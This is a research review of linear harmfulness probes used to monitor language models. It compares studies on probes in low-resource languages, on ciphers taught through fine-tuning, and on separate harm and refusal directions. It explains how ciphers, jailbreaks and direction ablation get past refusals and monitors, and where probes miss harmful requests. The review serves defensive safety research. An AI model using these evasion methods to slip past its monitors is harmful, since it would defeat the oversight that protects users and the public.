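In one text experiment, Verma and colleagues trained the classifier on English alone. They rewrote harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless comments from Toxicity Jigsaw as Python programs that store the text in a list, a stack or a string. With equal numbers of each, accuracy was close to 50% at first, but approached 100% after the classifier learned from fewer than five examples of the new format. Guard models given the same examples in their prompts improved much more slowly.

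The initial 50% could be due to a misplaced threshold rather than a poor ranking. The quick recovery makes this plausible, since a handful of examples can move a threshold but can hardly teach a new concept of harm. But Verma and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have settled the question.

The near-perfect result may also overstate what the classifier learned. AdvBench consists of instructions and Jigsaw of comments, so a few examples could have been enough for the classifier to tell the two apart. Harmless instructions in the same code format would be a better test.

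### Separate probes for 16 languages

Another approach is to train a new probe for each language, as Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) did for 16 languages other than English in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They used language models of 1.1 to 3 billion parameters and four encoders, which are smaller models that represent text but don't generate it. They trained each probe on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in its own language. The study therefore tests whether a linear probe can find a harm signal in those languages at all, not whether a probe trained on English transfers to them.

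To choose a layer, Ermellino and colleagues calculated a direction in each layer using linear discriminant analysis. This method takes the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations, then gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot among prompts of the same class. They picked the layer whose direction best separated 100 validation prompts, measured by AUROC, and trained the final probe there.

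They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

With Llama 3.2 3B, the strongest of the models, F1 ranged from 75.0% in Arabic to 83.5% in German. Russian, Hindi, Thai, Korean and Polish were between 76 and 79%, and the other nine languages were between 80 and 82%. The ranking of languages varied between models. F1 in Swedish was 80.8% with Llama 3.2 3B but 65.0% with Qwen2 1.5B, so how well the model handles a language seems to matter more than how much text exists in it.

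The study doesn't report false-positive rates, and F1 is a poor substitute. If half the prompts are harmful, flagging everything gives a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, for an F1 of 67%. Against that baseline, 75% is a modest result, and Qwen2 1.5B's 62.2% in Czech is no better than flagging everything. The Thai results also look unreliable. BERT, an older encoder trained on English, scored 73.7%, almost level with Llama 3.2 1B's 74.5%. When Ermellino and colleagues fitted a different kind of linear classifier to BERT's activations, the score dropped to 52.8%. Neither figure probably measures an understanding of harm in Thai.

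Ermellino and colleagues also claim causal evidence that models use the probes' directions, but their experiment tests only the probe. In English tests, they subtracted the direction from the activations of harmful prompts, passed the result back to the same probe, and found that it labelled the prompts harmless. A large enough subtraction will always change a linear probe's label, because subtracting α times the unit vector along w lowers the score w·x + b by α times the length of w. To show that the model uses the direction, the experiment would need to measure what the model does, as Arditi and colleagues did by counting refusals.

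### English-only probes in low-resource languages

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) is the most detailed test of a probe trained only on English. Balani and Panda trained linear probes on the last-token activations of English prompts in Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model designed for many languages. They then tested the probes on machine-translated prompts in nine other languages.

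They mainly tested whether the choice of harmless prompts affects the result. In the easy condition, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. In the hard condition, both came from XSTest, whose harmful prompts closely resemble its harmless ones. For each condition, they trained a new probe on 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts and chose the layer that worked best in English. The table gives AUROC.

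| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| French | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Spanish | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Mandarin | 99.9% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| Vietnamese | 100.0% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Arabic | 100.0% | 96.1% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| Hindi | 100.0% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
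| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% | 98.3% | 76.7% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% | 91.2% | 54.7% |

In the easy condition, the English probe appears to work almost universally across languages. In the hard condition, it still works well in seven languages, including English, but is much weaker in Telugu and Swahili and close to chance in Amharic. For Amharic in Qwen, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49.6 to 60.1%, which includes chance.

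Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts rank well above harmless ones even in low-resource languages. Balani and Panda argue that this comparison, which also used Alpaca, was too easy to show whether the representation of harm is intact. That criticism seems right, since translation into Amharic may preserve a prompt's topic better than the finer distinction between killing a person and killing a computer process.

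XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The paper describes the 200 harmful prompts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, which would leave nothing harmful to detect. The error is probably in the description and not in the experiment.

A bigger concern is that the test prompts are translations of the probe's training prompts. The probe for Qwen has 3,584 weights and only 450 training examples, so it can fit individual sentences. It may score well in French partly because the model represents each French prompt much like its English original, whose label the probe was trained on. It could do worse on new harmful requests in French. The overlap also makes the low scores more striking, because the probe failed in Amharic even on translations of its training prompts.

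Poor translation could explain some of the drop. Balani and Panda translated each prompt back into English and measured how much its short character sequences overlapped with those of the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same overlap, about 68 on a scale of 0 to 100, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 20.8 points in Telugu, 3.9 in Arabic and 1.9 in Vietnamese between easy and hard prompts. General translation quality therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, the label of an XSTest prompt can depend on a single word, and mistranslating that word would hardly change the overlap. Having a native speaker check whether the harmless prompts still sound harmless would be more convincing.

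Low-resource languages also tend to break into more tokens. Qwen averaged 8.2 tokens per English word for Telugu and 5.2 for Amharic, and languages with more tokens per word tended to have larger drops. But Hindi averaged 5.3 and dropped only 6.9 points. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate the effect of tokenization from that of having little training text.

They conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages, but the evidence clearly shows only that the English probe degrades. They chose each layer by its results in English, and the best layer may differ in other languages. Ivanova found that refusal directions in Bashkir and Tajik line up with the English one at different layers. Amharic might also represent the distinction along a different direction. Training a probe on Amharic versions of the same prompts and testing it on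 new prompts would help settle whether the representation itself degrades. Either way, a developer who has only English examples would get a probe that works less well in these languages.

Oppong and colleagues also trained a probe on English and applied it to prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It often gave harmful prompts in Twi and Hausa a low probability of being unsafe. The probability was higher for Amharic in some models, and much higher for Swahili in Llama than for the other three languages. In Mistral, the probe also gave harmful Swahili prompts fairly high probabilities, although they lay slightly less far along the English refusal direction than harmless ones did. The probe may have picked up some other sign of harm, or Swahili may have raised the probabilities for all prompts, and the results for harmful prompts alone can't show which explanation is right.

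The danger of a missed request depends partly on how well the model can use the language. Native speakers working with Oppong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 often produced corrupted script in Amharic, so a missed Amharic request may yield little that is useful to an attacker. Swahili is more worrying because, in one example, Mistral understood a harmful request and answered it in coherent, grammatical Swahili. Balani and Panda's AUROC of 77 to 79% in Swahili came from other models, but it suggests that an English probe would have trouble separating such requests from harmless ones that sound similar.

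### Resetting the threshold

Balani and Panda report only ranking results, which don't show how many prompts an English threshold would flag. Thresholds can fail even within one language. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

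Aziz and colleagues tested how much a few examples in the target language help. They kept the direction from ten high-resource languages fixed and either reused its threshold or chose a new one. The reused threshold often worked badly in low-resource languages, especially in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved F1. With so few examples, moving the threshold usually worked better than calculating a new direction from the same prompts.

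They also retrained OMNIGUARD on only the ten high-resource languages and then fine-tuned it on examples from each low-resource language. Simpler classifiers, based on ten directions from the high-resource languages, matched or beat it with the same number of examples. Transfer doesn't seem to require OMNIGUARD's more flexible network.

Further tests used harmful prompts that native speakers had translated, written or edited. One set of prompts, IndoSafety, covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. With one harmful and one harmless example per language, the best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts let through) of 90.2% in Gemma 2 9B, 89.3% in Qwen and 71.3% in Llama. These results make it less likely that the method works only on machine-translated attacks. But the harmless prompts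 came from Alpaca, so the results don't resolve Balani and Panda's objection.

A developer may not have examples in every language, so Aziz and colleagues also added examples from one low-resource language and tested the classifier on others. In Gemma, F1 averaged 91.2% when the examples came from the language being tested and 90.8% when they came from another. The figures were 84.3% and 79.2% in Qwen, and 80.4% and 62.8% in Llama. Swahili examples might therefore be enough to prepare a Gemma probe for Khmer or Sinhala, but a Llama probe would probably need examples in each language it covers.

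## Harmfulness probes on ciphers the model has learned to read

Ciphers allow a cleaner test of comprehension than natural languages do, because researchers can fine-tune a model to read a cipher and apply the same probe before and after doing so. In OMNIGUARD's results, by contrast, low accuracy on a cipher could mean either that the classifier failed or that the model couldn't read the text.

Two studies have tested probes on models fine-tuned in this way, and their results seem to conflict. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe worked almost as well on ciphers it wasn't trained on as on plain text, provided that the model could read them. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, even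 though the models could read them. The models were open, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so neither study shows directly what happens in a frontier model that learned a cipher during pretraining.

### The same probe before and after the model learns a cipher

He and colleagues wanted to monitor conversations while the model is still writing, without raising an alarm at every technical term. Their probe extends a design from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). For each token t, it joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, ψₜ, and computes a weighted sum:

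zₜ = w·ψₜ + b

In the biology experiments, the activations are the outputs of each layer's attention step, which worked better in Llama 3.1 8B than the residual stream did. The probe then averages the latest 16 token scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In training, the score for a whole exchange is the average of its eight highest-scoring windows. This is meant to require several pieces of evidence, not just one alarming word. But the windows overlap, so a single word with an extreme score can still raise 16 of them. Training also penalizes such spikes in harmless exchanges.

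When the probe is running, it smooths the scores further, weighting the latest window 10% and the running score 90%. A developer could stop the conversation once the running score crosses a threshold. He and colleagues report only AUROC for the cipher experiment, so it doesn't test a threshold. In other experiments, they set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless exchanges in the test set, which a developer couldn't do for a cipher that nobody had anticipated.

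In the cipher experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to read five ciphers and the probe was left unchanged. The table gives the probe's AUROC, which was 99.90% on plain text.

| Cipher family | Model can't read the cipher | Model fine-tuned to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric encoding | 61.3% | 98.0% |
| Transposition (first cipher) | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Transposition (second cipher) | 64.2% | 98.9% |
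| Grid substitution | 61.5% | 97.1% |
| Letter substitution | 61.5% | 98.7% |

Three other probe designs gave similar results, 57 to 67% before fine-tuning and 96 to 99% afterwards. The abstract's figure of more than 98.85% is slightly overstated, since the main probe exceeded it on only one of the five ciphers.

The low scores before fine-tuning fit the finding in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) that this model, Llama 3.1 8B, can't decode Base64 or a simple letter-shift cipher without special training. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports a similar pattern with other plain-text probes. Their AUROC was 27 to 46% when the model couldn't read the cipher, but they could detect harmful content once the model had learned to read it.

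An AUROC of around 60% on unreadable text is a little better than guessing, but it could reflect prompt length rather than harm, since encoding a prompt doesn't hide how long it was. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that length alone distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, a widely used collection, with an AUROC of 65.4%.

The jump after fine-tuning is strong evidence that the probe doesn't depend on English words. A letter-substitution cipher changes every word, so a probe that responded only to particular tokens would have detected nothing. The probe must be detecting something the model has decoded. On this point, the result favours the comprehension view over the narrow-transfer view, under which the probe should fail on a cipher absent from the safety data.

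The probe could still be detecting the topic rather than the harm. He and colleagues have two biology test sets. One compares attacks with ordinary conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, and the other consists entirely of conversations about biology. They don't specify which one they enciphered, but it was probably the one with ordinary chats. The probe's AUROC averaged 98.21% across the two sets, so if it scored 99.90% on one, it scored only about 96.5% on the other, and the lower score probably belongs to the all-biology set, which is clearly harder. On a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10%, the probe scored 96.0% on the set with ordinary chats and 68.3% on the all-biology set. A probe that only recognised biology would do well at distinguishing conversations about bioweapons from everyday ones, in a cipher or in English.

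The same caution applies to a language experiment in the paper. A probe trained only on English had an AUROC of 99.88% on English and 99.66% on other languages. Training on the same number of examples from all languages raised the AUROC on other languages only to 99.74%. But the test again compared attacks with WildChat conversations, the kind of easy comparison that Balani and Panda criticised, and it combined all the other languages in one figure.

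### The effect of adding ciphers to the training data

If a company lets customers fine-tune its models, a customer could teach a model a secret cipher and then use it to make harmful requests that text filters can't read. Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark, Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness (CIFR), to test defences against this. They used Llama 3.1 70B because smaller Llama models reasoned poorly in cipher, and they fine-tuned a separate copy for each cipher and for each of several legitimate tasks, such as answering questions about proteins.

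Their probe is simpler than He and colleagues'. It takes the activation x at the last token, from layer 32 of the model's 80, and turns a weighted sum into an estimated probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Youstra and colleagues do not average over tokens or layers. They compare three thresholds and leave the choice to the provider. Most middle layers worked about as well as layer 32.

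The researchers trained the probe on activations pooled from many fine-tuned copies of the model. Its training data used a numeric encoding, two letter substitutions with different keys, and a steganographic cipher, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text. They tested the probe on separate prompts, including some in ciphers it was not trained on. They compared it with a Claude Sonnet model that read the text and with the fine-tuned model's own judgement. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each method caught.

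| Test cipher | In the probe's training data? | Probe | Claude | Model judging itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric encoding | Same cipher | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Steganographic (first cipher) | Same cipher | 100% | 45.8% | 87.4% |
| Steganographic (second cipher) | Same family | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |
| Letter substitution, new key | Same family | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Grid substitution | New family | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% |

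OpenAI's moderation tool, an ordinary text filter, caught 0.2% of the prompts in the second steganographic cipher and none in the others.

The probe generalized well, though the new family is similar to ciphers it was trained on. Youstra and colleagues describe the grid cipher as a simple substitution, and the training data already included ciphers that replace one character at a time. They had planned to include two more secure ciphers, but left them out because the model couldn't write harmful answers in them.

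When trained on plain text alone, the full probe had only a limited ability to detect harmful requests in unfamiliar ciphers. Adding a single cipher family to the training data improved detection greatly, and each further family helped somewhat more. The paper concludes that with enough variety in the training ciphers, the probe learns a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the encoding.

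### The missing harmless ciphertext

The improvement could simply mean that the probe learned to label all enciphered text as harmful. Every prompt that Youstra and colleagues gave to a cipher-trained model was harmful, so such a probe would have scored just as well without detecting harm.

The results for Claude suggest that the benchmark rewards flagging visible encoding. Claude had instructions to look out for encoded messages and to mark anything doubtful as unsafe. It caught every harmful prompt in the letter-substitution, grid and numeric ciphers, which are visibly encoded, but missed more than half of those in the first steganographic cipher, which looks like ordinary writing.

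The probe also caught the steganographic prompts, so it wasn't just responding to garbled characters. But it could have been detecting the unusual style of text that carries the hidden message. It could also have been detecting which model produced the activations, because the harmless prompts all went to models fine-tuned on legitimate tasks. Any lasting effect of cipher training on the activations would then have predicted the right label.

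Youstra and colleagues deliberately left out harmless ciphertext because they didn't define what legitimate use of a cipher-trained model would be. A company willing to block every secret cipher may only need a probe that detects ciphers. But the omission matters when the results are used as evidence that the probe detects harm in enciphered text, or to predict how often it would flag someone who encodes text for an innocent reason.

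Zhang and colleagues show that testing with only harmful prompts can be very misleading. They gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, first in plain text and then with some letters replaced by lookalikes from another alphabet. The models could read this encoding without fine-tuning. The table shows how often the models refused.

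| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

All four models look about equally safe when judged only on encoded harmful requests. But Llama refused all the harmless requests too, while Qwen could still tell many of them from harmful ones. Much of Llama's reaction was to a short introduction saying that the request was encoded, rather than to the encoding itself. When Zhang and colleagues put the same introduction before plain harmless requests, Llama refused 83% of them.

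They measured refusals rather than probe scores, but a probe could react to an encoding in the same way. A test of a probe therefore needs harmless prompts in the same cipher as the harmful ones, given to the same model with the same introduction.

The experiment by He and colleagues probably meets this standard. They write in their appendix that they applied each cipher to the text of the user's turns, without distinguishing harmful exchanges from harmless ones, but they don't explicitly confirm that they enciphered the harmless ones. The results before fine-tuning make it likely that they did. If the harmless text had stayed in English, the probe would have been separating gibberish from readable conversation, and it would be a strange coincidence for four probe designs to score close to 60% on all five ciphers.

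Recognising the cipher could explain an AUROC of 97 to 99% unless the harmless exchanges were enciphered as well as the harmful ones. Testing each fine-tuned model on a cipher it hasn't learned would strengthen the result. The AUROC should stay near 60% if the improvement comes from reading the text rather than from another effect of fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a plain-text harm direction works on encoded text, this time with matching harmless prompts. On prompts they had not used to find the direction, AUROC was only 61.8 to 81.1%, below its level on plain text. They withdrew an earlier finding that the direction distinguished the two groups almost perfectly in all four models. That test had used encoded versions of the same prompts they had used to find the direction. A model that can decode a prompt gives it activations similar to those of the original, so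 the direction could score well by fitting individual prompts.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, reusing the training prompts in the test set raised AUROC by 19 to 38 percentage points when the amount of training data was equal. This gives some idea of how much Balani and Panda's results might be inflated, since they tested their probes on translations of the training prompts. The study by He and colleagues used separate test data, so overlap probably isn't why its figures are so much higher than Zhang and colleagues'. A more likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues matched their harmless prompts to the harmful ones by theme. They also had only 100 prompts of each kind, and they caution that their result can't show whether the encoding weakens the model's representation of harm or only makes it harder to detect with this direction.

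### Ranking and thresholds

The two studies also measure success differently, and this alone could explain the conflict. Youstra and colleagues report how many harmful prompts their probe catches at a threshold, whereas He and colleagues report how well theirs ranks exchanges.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a probe flags prompts that score above zero, and enciphering a prompt shifts its score by a fixed amount. In the first row, the probe is trained on plain text and the shift is −4. In the second, the developer adds harmful ciphertext to the training data, which changes the shift to +4.

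| Training data | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Enciphered, harmful | Enciphered, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3 | −3 | −1 | −7 |
| With harmful ciphertext added | 3 | −3 | 7 | 1 |

The plain-text probe flags no harmful enciphered requests, yet it scores all of them above the harmless ones (an AUROC of 100%). Adding the new training data raises the detection rate from zero to 100% and leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the probe then also flags every harmless enciphered prompt. A study like Youstra and colleagues' would report a large improvement, while one like He and colleagues' would find that the original probe already worked.

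Tests in English have shown that real thresholds can fail this badly, but neither cipher study has the data to confirm that a threshold failed here. He et al. don't report how many enciphered attacks would cross a threshold set on plain text. Youstra et al.'s benchmark has no harmless enciphered prompts, so it can't be used to measure whether a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones within a cipher.

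A high AUROC can also hide a considerable loss at low false-positive rates. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, their AUROC is:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate is Φ(d − 2.33). The plain-text AUROC of 99.90% corresponds to d = 4.37 and a detection rate of 98%. The enciphered AUROCs of 97.1 to 98.9% correspond to d = 2.67 to 3.26 and detection rates of 64 to 82%. These rates are for a threshold reset for each cipher, so a threshold fixed on plain text could do worse.

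These are rough estimates, because real scores rarely follow such neat curves. He and colleagues' other results show that a small change in AUROC can accompany a large change in the detection rate at low false-positive rates. Their design improved average AUROC on biology by only 0.81 points over the earlier one, from 97.40% to 98.21%, but they report a 35.55% improvement in the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

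### Other differences between the studies

Youstra and colleagues' probe reads only the last token, while He and colleagues' covers the whole exchange. *Represented but misread* (2026) suggests why this difference could matter after fine-tuning. It took probes trained on base models to detect who had written a text and applied them to the same models after further training. The probes lost little accuracy on the tokens of the text itself but transferred only partly at the final position, where the model prepares its answer. If harm behaves like authorship, which it may not, a plain-text probe on the last token would lose more accuracy from cipher training than one that reads every token.

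Encoded prompts are also usually longer, and *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found that extra length alone can make a probe on the last token unreliable. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.83 on the original prompts but 0.16 to 0.73 on prompts adapted for another purpose, and padding of the same length had a similar effect. Youstra et al.'s plain-text probe may therefore have failed for reasons that have little to do with encryption. They compared layers but not tokens. He et al. compared four ways of combining tokens and found differences of less than two percentage points on the ciphers the model had learned, but none of the four relied on the last token alone.

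Probes could also work better if they read the answer as well as the request. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a different kind of attack, in which the last token of the prompt looks harmless but the first tokens of the answer show that the model is about to write something harmful. He et al. trained their probe on full exchanges, which averaged about 3,000 tokens in the biology and chemistry data, but their cipher test may not have benefited from this. AUROC was near 60% when the model couldn't read the request. It should have been higher if the test had included harmful answers in plain English, because the probe should have detected many of them. Youstra et al. mention collecting activations for completions as well as prompts, so the two probes may differ less in this respect than their descriptions suggest.

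The studies differ more clearly in the types of harm they tested. He and colleagues used ciphered requests about biological weapons, whereas Youstra and colleagues used AdvBench, which covers many kinds of harm. A probe for biological weapons can do well largely by detecting that one subject, while a general probe may rely more on how people phrase harmful requests, as earlier tests on English found. Neither study tested its ciphers on the other's kind of harm.

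The most easily overlooked difference is in the training data. He and colleagues didn't train their probe on any of the five test ciphers, but they didn't train it only on plain requests either. Its harmful biology examples came from attacks that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes in general terms, in which the request is scattered through harmless material and the answer is disguised. The probe had therefore learned to detect harm in text that doesn't look like a plain harmful request. Youstra and colleagues found that adding the first cipher family to the training data makes the largest difference, and these disguised exchanges may have had the same effect.

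He and colleagues could check this fairly easily by testing their chemistry probe on ciphers, which they didn't report doing. They trained that probe on synthetic questions without this kind of disguise, so if it did as well as the biology probe, the disguised training data couldn't be the explanation.

A shifted threshold and the disguised training data seem the most plausible reasons for the conflict, because either could produce a large difference without any disagreement about what the model represents. Model size is a less likely reason. If comprehension were the limiting factor, the plain-text probe should have done better in Youstra and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter one, and it apparently did worse. Their finding that small models reason poorly in cipher suggests that a model may understand enough of an enciphered request for a probe to detect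 it before the model can use the cipher well enough to give a good answer.

The models in these tests learned the cipher in advance. A model that works out a cipher from instructions in the prompt may not have decoded the request when a probe is applied at the request's last token.

### Harm along many directions

Youstra and colleagues also tested how many directions in the activations carry information about harm. They fitted a probe at layer 32 and measured its AUROC, then removed the probe's direction from the activations and fitted a new, orthogonal probe to what was left. They repeated this 500 times. The probes remained almost perfect for about the first 100 directions and better than chance until about the 300th, out of the model's 8,192 dimensions.

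They conclude that harm occupies a subspace of many directions, and that any single probe may miss harmful content that shows up along the others. This is a fair warning for detectors, because a linear probe measures only movement along its own direction. If a new cipher weakens the signal there but preserves it along other directions, the probe won't trigger even though the model still represents the harm.

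However, the number of directions is not a count of different kinds of harm. Suppose that harmful prompts have the activation (2, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0). A probe that reads only the first number separates them perfectly. Once that number is removed, a second probe can separate them just as well using the other one. The two probes use perpendicular directions, but the groups differ only along (1, 1). Ablating (1, 1) would turn (2, 2) into (0, 0), and neither probe could then separate the groups.

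So the finding doesn't contradict Arditi and colleagues' result that ablating one direction can largely stop a model from refusing. Their direction can combine small contributions from thousands of dimensions, and they chose it for its effect on the model's behaviour, while Youstra and colleagues' directions only have to predict a label. Ablating one direction could stop a model from refusing while many others still indicate that the request is harmful.

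The lack of harmless ciphertext weakens this finding too. Cipher training and enciphered prompts probably change activations in many ways, and each change would separate the harmful prompts from most of the harmless ones. Some of the 100 directions may therefore indicate a cipher or a cipher-trained model rather than harmfulness.

Youstra and colleagues tried to show that the directions affect behaviour by adding them to the activations while the model answered a plain English question about hacking. At high strengths, the model sometimes gave instructions instead of refusing. But it did so whether they added or subtracted the first direction, and at low strengths it refused either way. If that direction controlled the model's internal measure of harmfulness, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. Any large change to the activations may disrupt refusal, and repeating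 the test with random directions of the same size would show whether these directions have a specific effect.

The redundancy could also help a safeguard that relies on one direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that further training rotated the direction pointing from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet applying the old probe to the new model lowered AUROC on XSTest by at most 1.1 percentage points. In the distilled models, the probe kept 88 to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82 to 86% that the angle alone would predict. Part of the change probably lay in directions that the probe doesn't read. A developer could also combine several probes at right angles to one another, so that an input would have to suppress the signal along all of them to escape detection. Training those probes on harmless ciphertext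 as well would keep them from all learning to recognise the cipher.

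## Encoded requests whose meaning appears too late for refusal

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, because recognising harm and refusing depend on partly different activations. An encoded request may therefore succeed even if the model works out what it means, if this happens only after the computations that normally start a refusal have run. This is more likely in a model that has to decode the request as it goes along than in one fine-tuned on the cipher.

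### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the fixed markers that follow it, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Removing these markers lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Part of the refusal therefore seems to form after the request has ended.

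To find out what each token represents, the researchers looked at prompts that the models had handled wrongly. They took the average activation for harmful prompts that a model refused and the average for harmless prompts that it answered, then scored each mishandled prompt's activation h by its similarity to the two averages:

s(h) = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

At the end of the instruction, the average score was positive for harmful prompts, even when the model answered them, and negative for harmless prompts, even when the model refused them. At the last marker, the score depended on the model's response, with a positive average for prompts it refused and a negative average for prompts it answered. Subtracting the averages at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction, and subtracting them at the last marker gives a refusal direction. The cosine similarity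 between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Adding either direction to harmless requests can make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, so this test can't separate them. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which also sounds like a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed "Certainly" to "No". Adding or subtracting the refusal direction in the same way didn't change the answers. This is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction mainly affects whether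 the reply sounds like a refusal.

Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high. The researchers used this finding in a detector called Latent Guard, which averages s(h) over all layers at the end of the instruction and flags the prompt if the average is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table shows the share of prompts that Latent Guard classified correctly, with the result for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter guard model, in brackets.

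| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with an optimised suffix | 100% (100%) | 91.0% (99.2%) | 100% (97.8%) |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6% (0%) | 65.0% (6.8%) | 75.0% (17.8%) |
| Jailbreaks with a template | 100% (76.0%) | 100% (50.0%) | 53.5% (91.4%) |
| Ordinary harmful prompts that the model answered | 93.9% (45.5%) | 59.3% (37.3%) | 54.6% (59.4%) |
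| Harmless prompts that the model refused | 100% (84.4%) | 78.5% (50.0%) | 91.6% (50.0%) |

Latent Guard did well for a detector that uses so little compute, and the last row shows that it didn't do so by flagging everything. But it missed more than 40% of the ordinary harmful prompts that Llama 3 and Qwen2 had answered. In those cases the harm signal was too weak, as it sometimes was with persuasion. Fine-tuning the models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness score, which fits the finding that probes can keep working after fine-tuning on a cipher.

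None of these jailbreaks hides the request in a cipher. Latent Guard reads the last token of the instruction, so it could catch an encoded request only if the model had decoded enough of it by that point.

### How an attention head starts a refusal

If harm and refusal are separate signals, something in the model has to turn the harm signal into refusal. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for it among the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Gemma-2-2B, with 120 pairs of prompts that each matched a sensitive prompt with a harmless one of similar structure. One pair for Qwen asked what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

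In Qwen, the head that starts the refusal process acts mostly through other heads. It therefore ranks only 292nd of 1,152 when heads are ranked by how much each one directly raises the probability of refusal words at the output. The heads that rank highest on this measure are in the deepest layers.

Frank found it by swapping activations. For each pair, let ℓ be the average negative log-probability per token of the model's normal answer to the harmless prompt. A higher ℓ means that the model finds that answer less likely. It is usually higher after the sensitive prompt, and the gap is:

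G = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(harmless)

Frank then replaced one head's activations on the sensitive prompt with those from the harmless prompt, and did the reverse:

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's harmless activations)] / G

sufficiency = [ℓ(harmless, with the head's sensitive activations) − ℓ(harmless)] / G

In an invented example, ℓ is 3.0 after the sensitive prompt and 1.0 after the harmless one, so G is 2.0. If swapping one head lowers ℓ from 3.0 to 2.9, that head has a necessity of 5%, because the drop of 0.1 is 5% of G. A head with both necessity and sufficiency may start the process, and Frank calls it a gate. A head with necessity but little sufficiency probably strengthens a signal that began elsewhere.

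The best candidate heads, in layer 17 of Qwen and layer 13 of both Phi and Gemma, had small effects. Necessity was 1.1% and sufficiency 0.3% in Qwen, compared with 3.4% and 3.3% in Phi, and 8.5% and 1.3% in Gemma. In Qwen, Frank had narrowed the search to ten heads before swapping, so one of the other heads may be a stronger gate.

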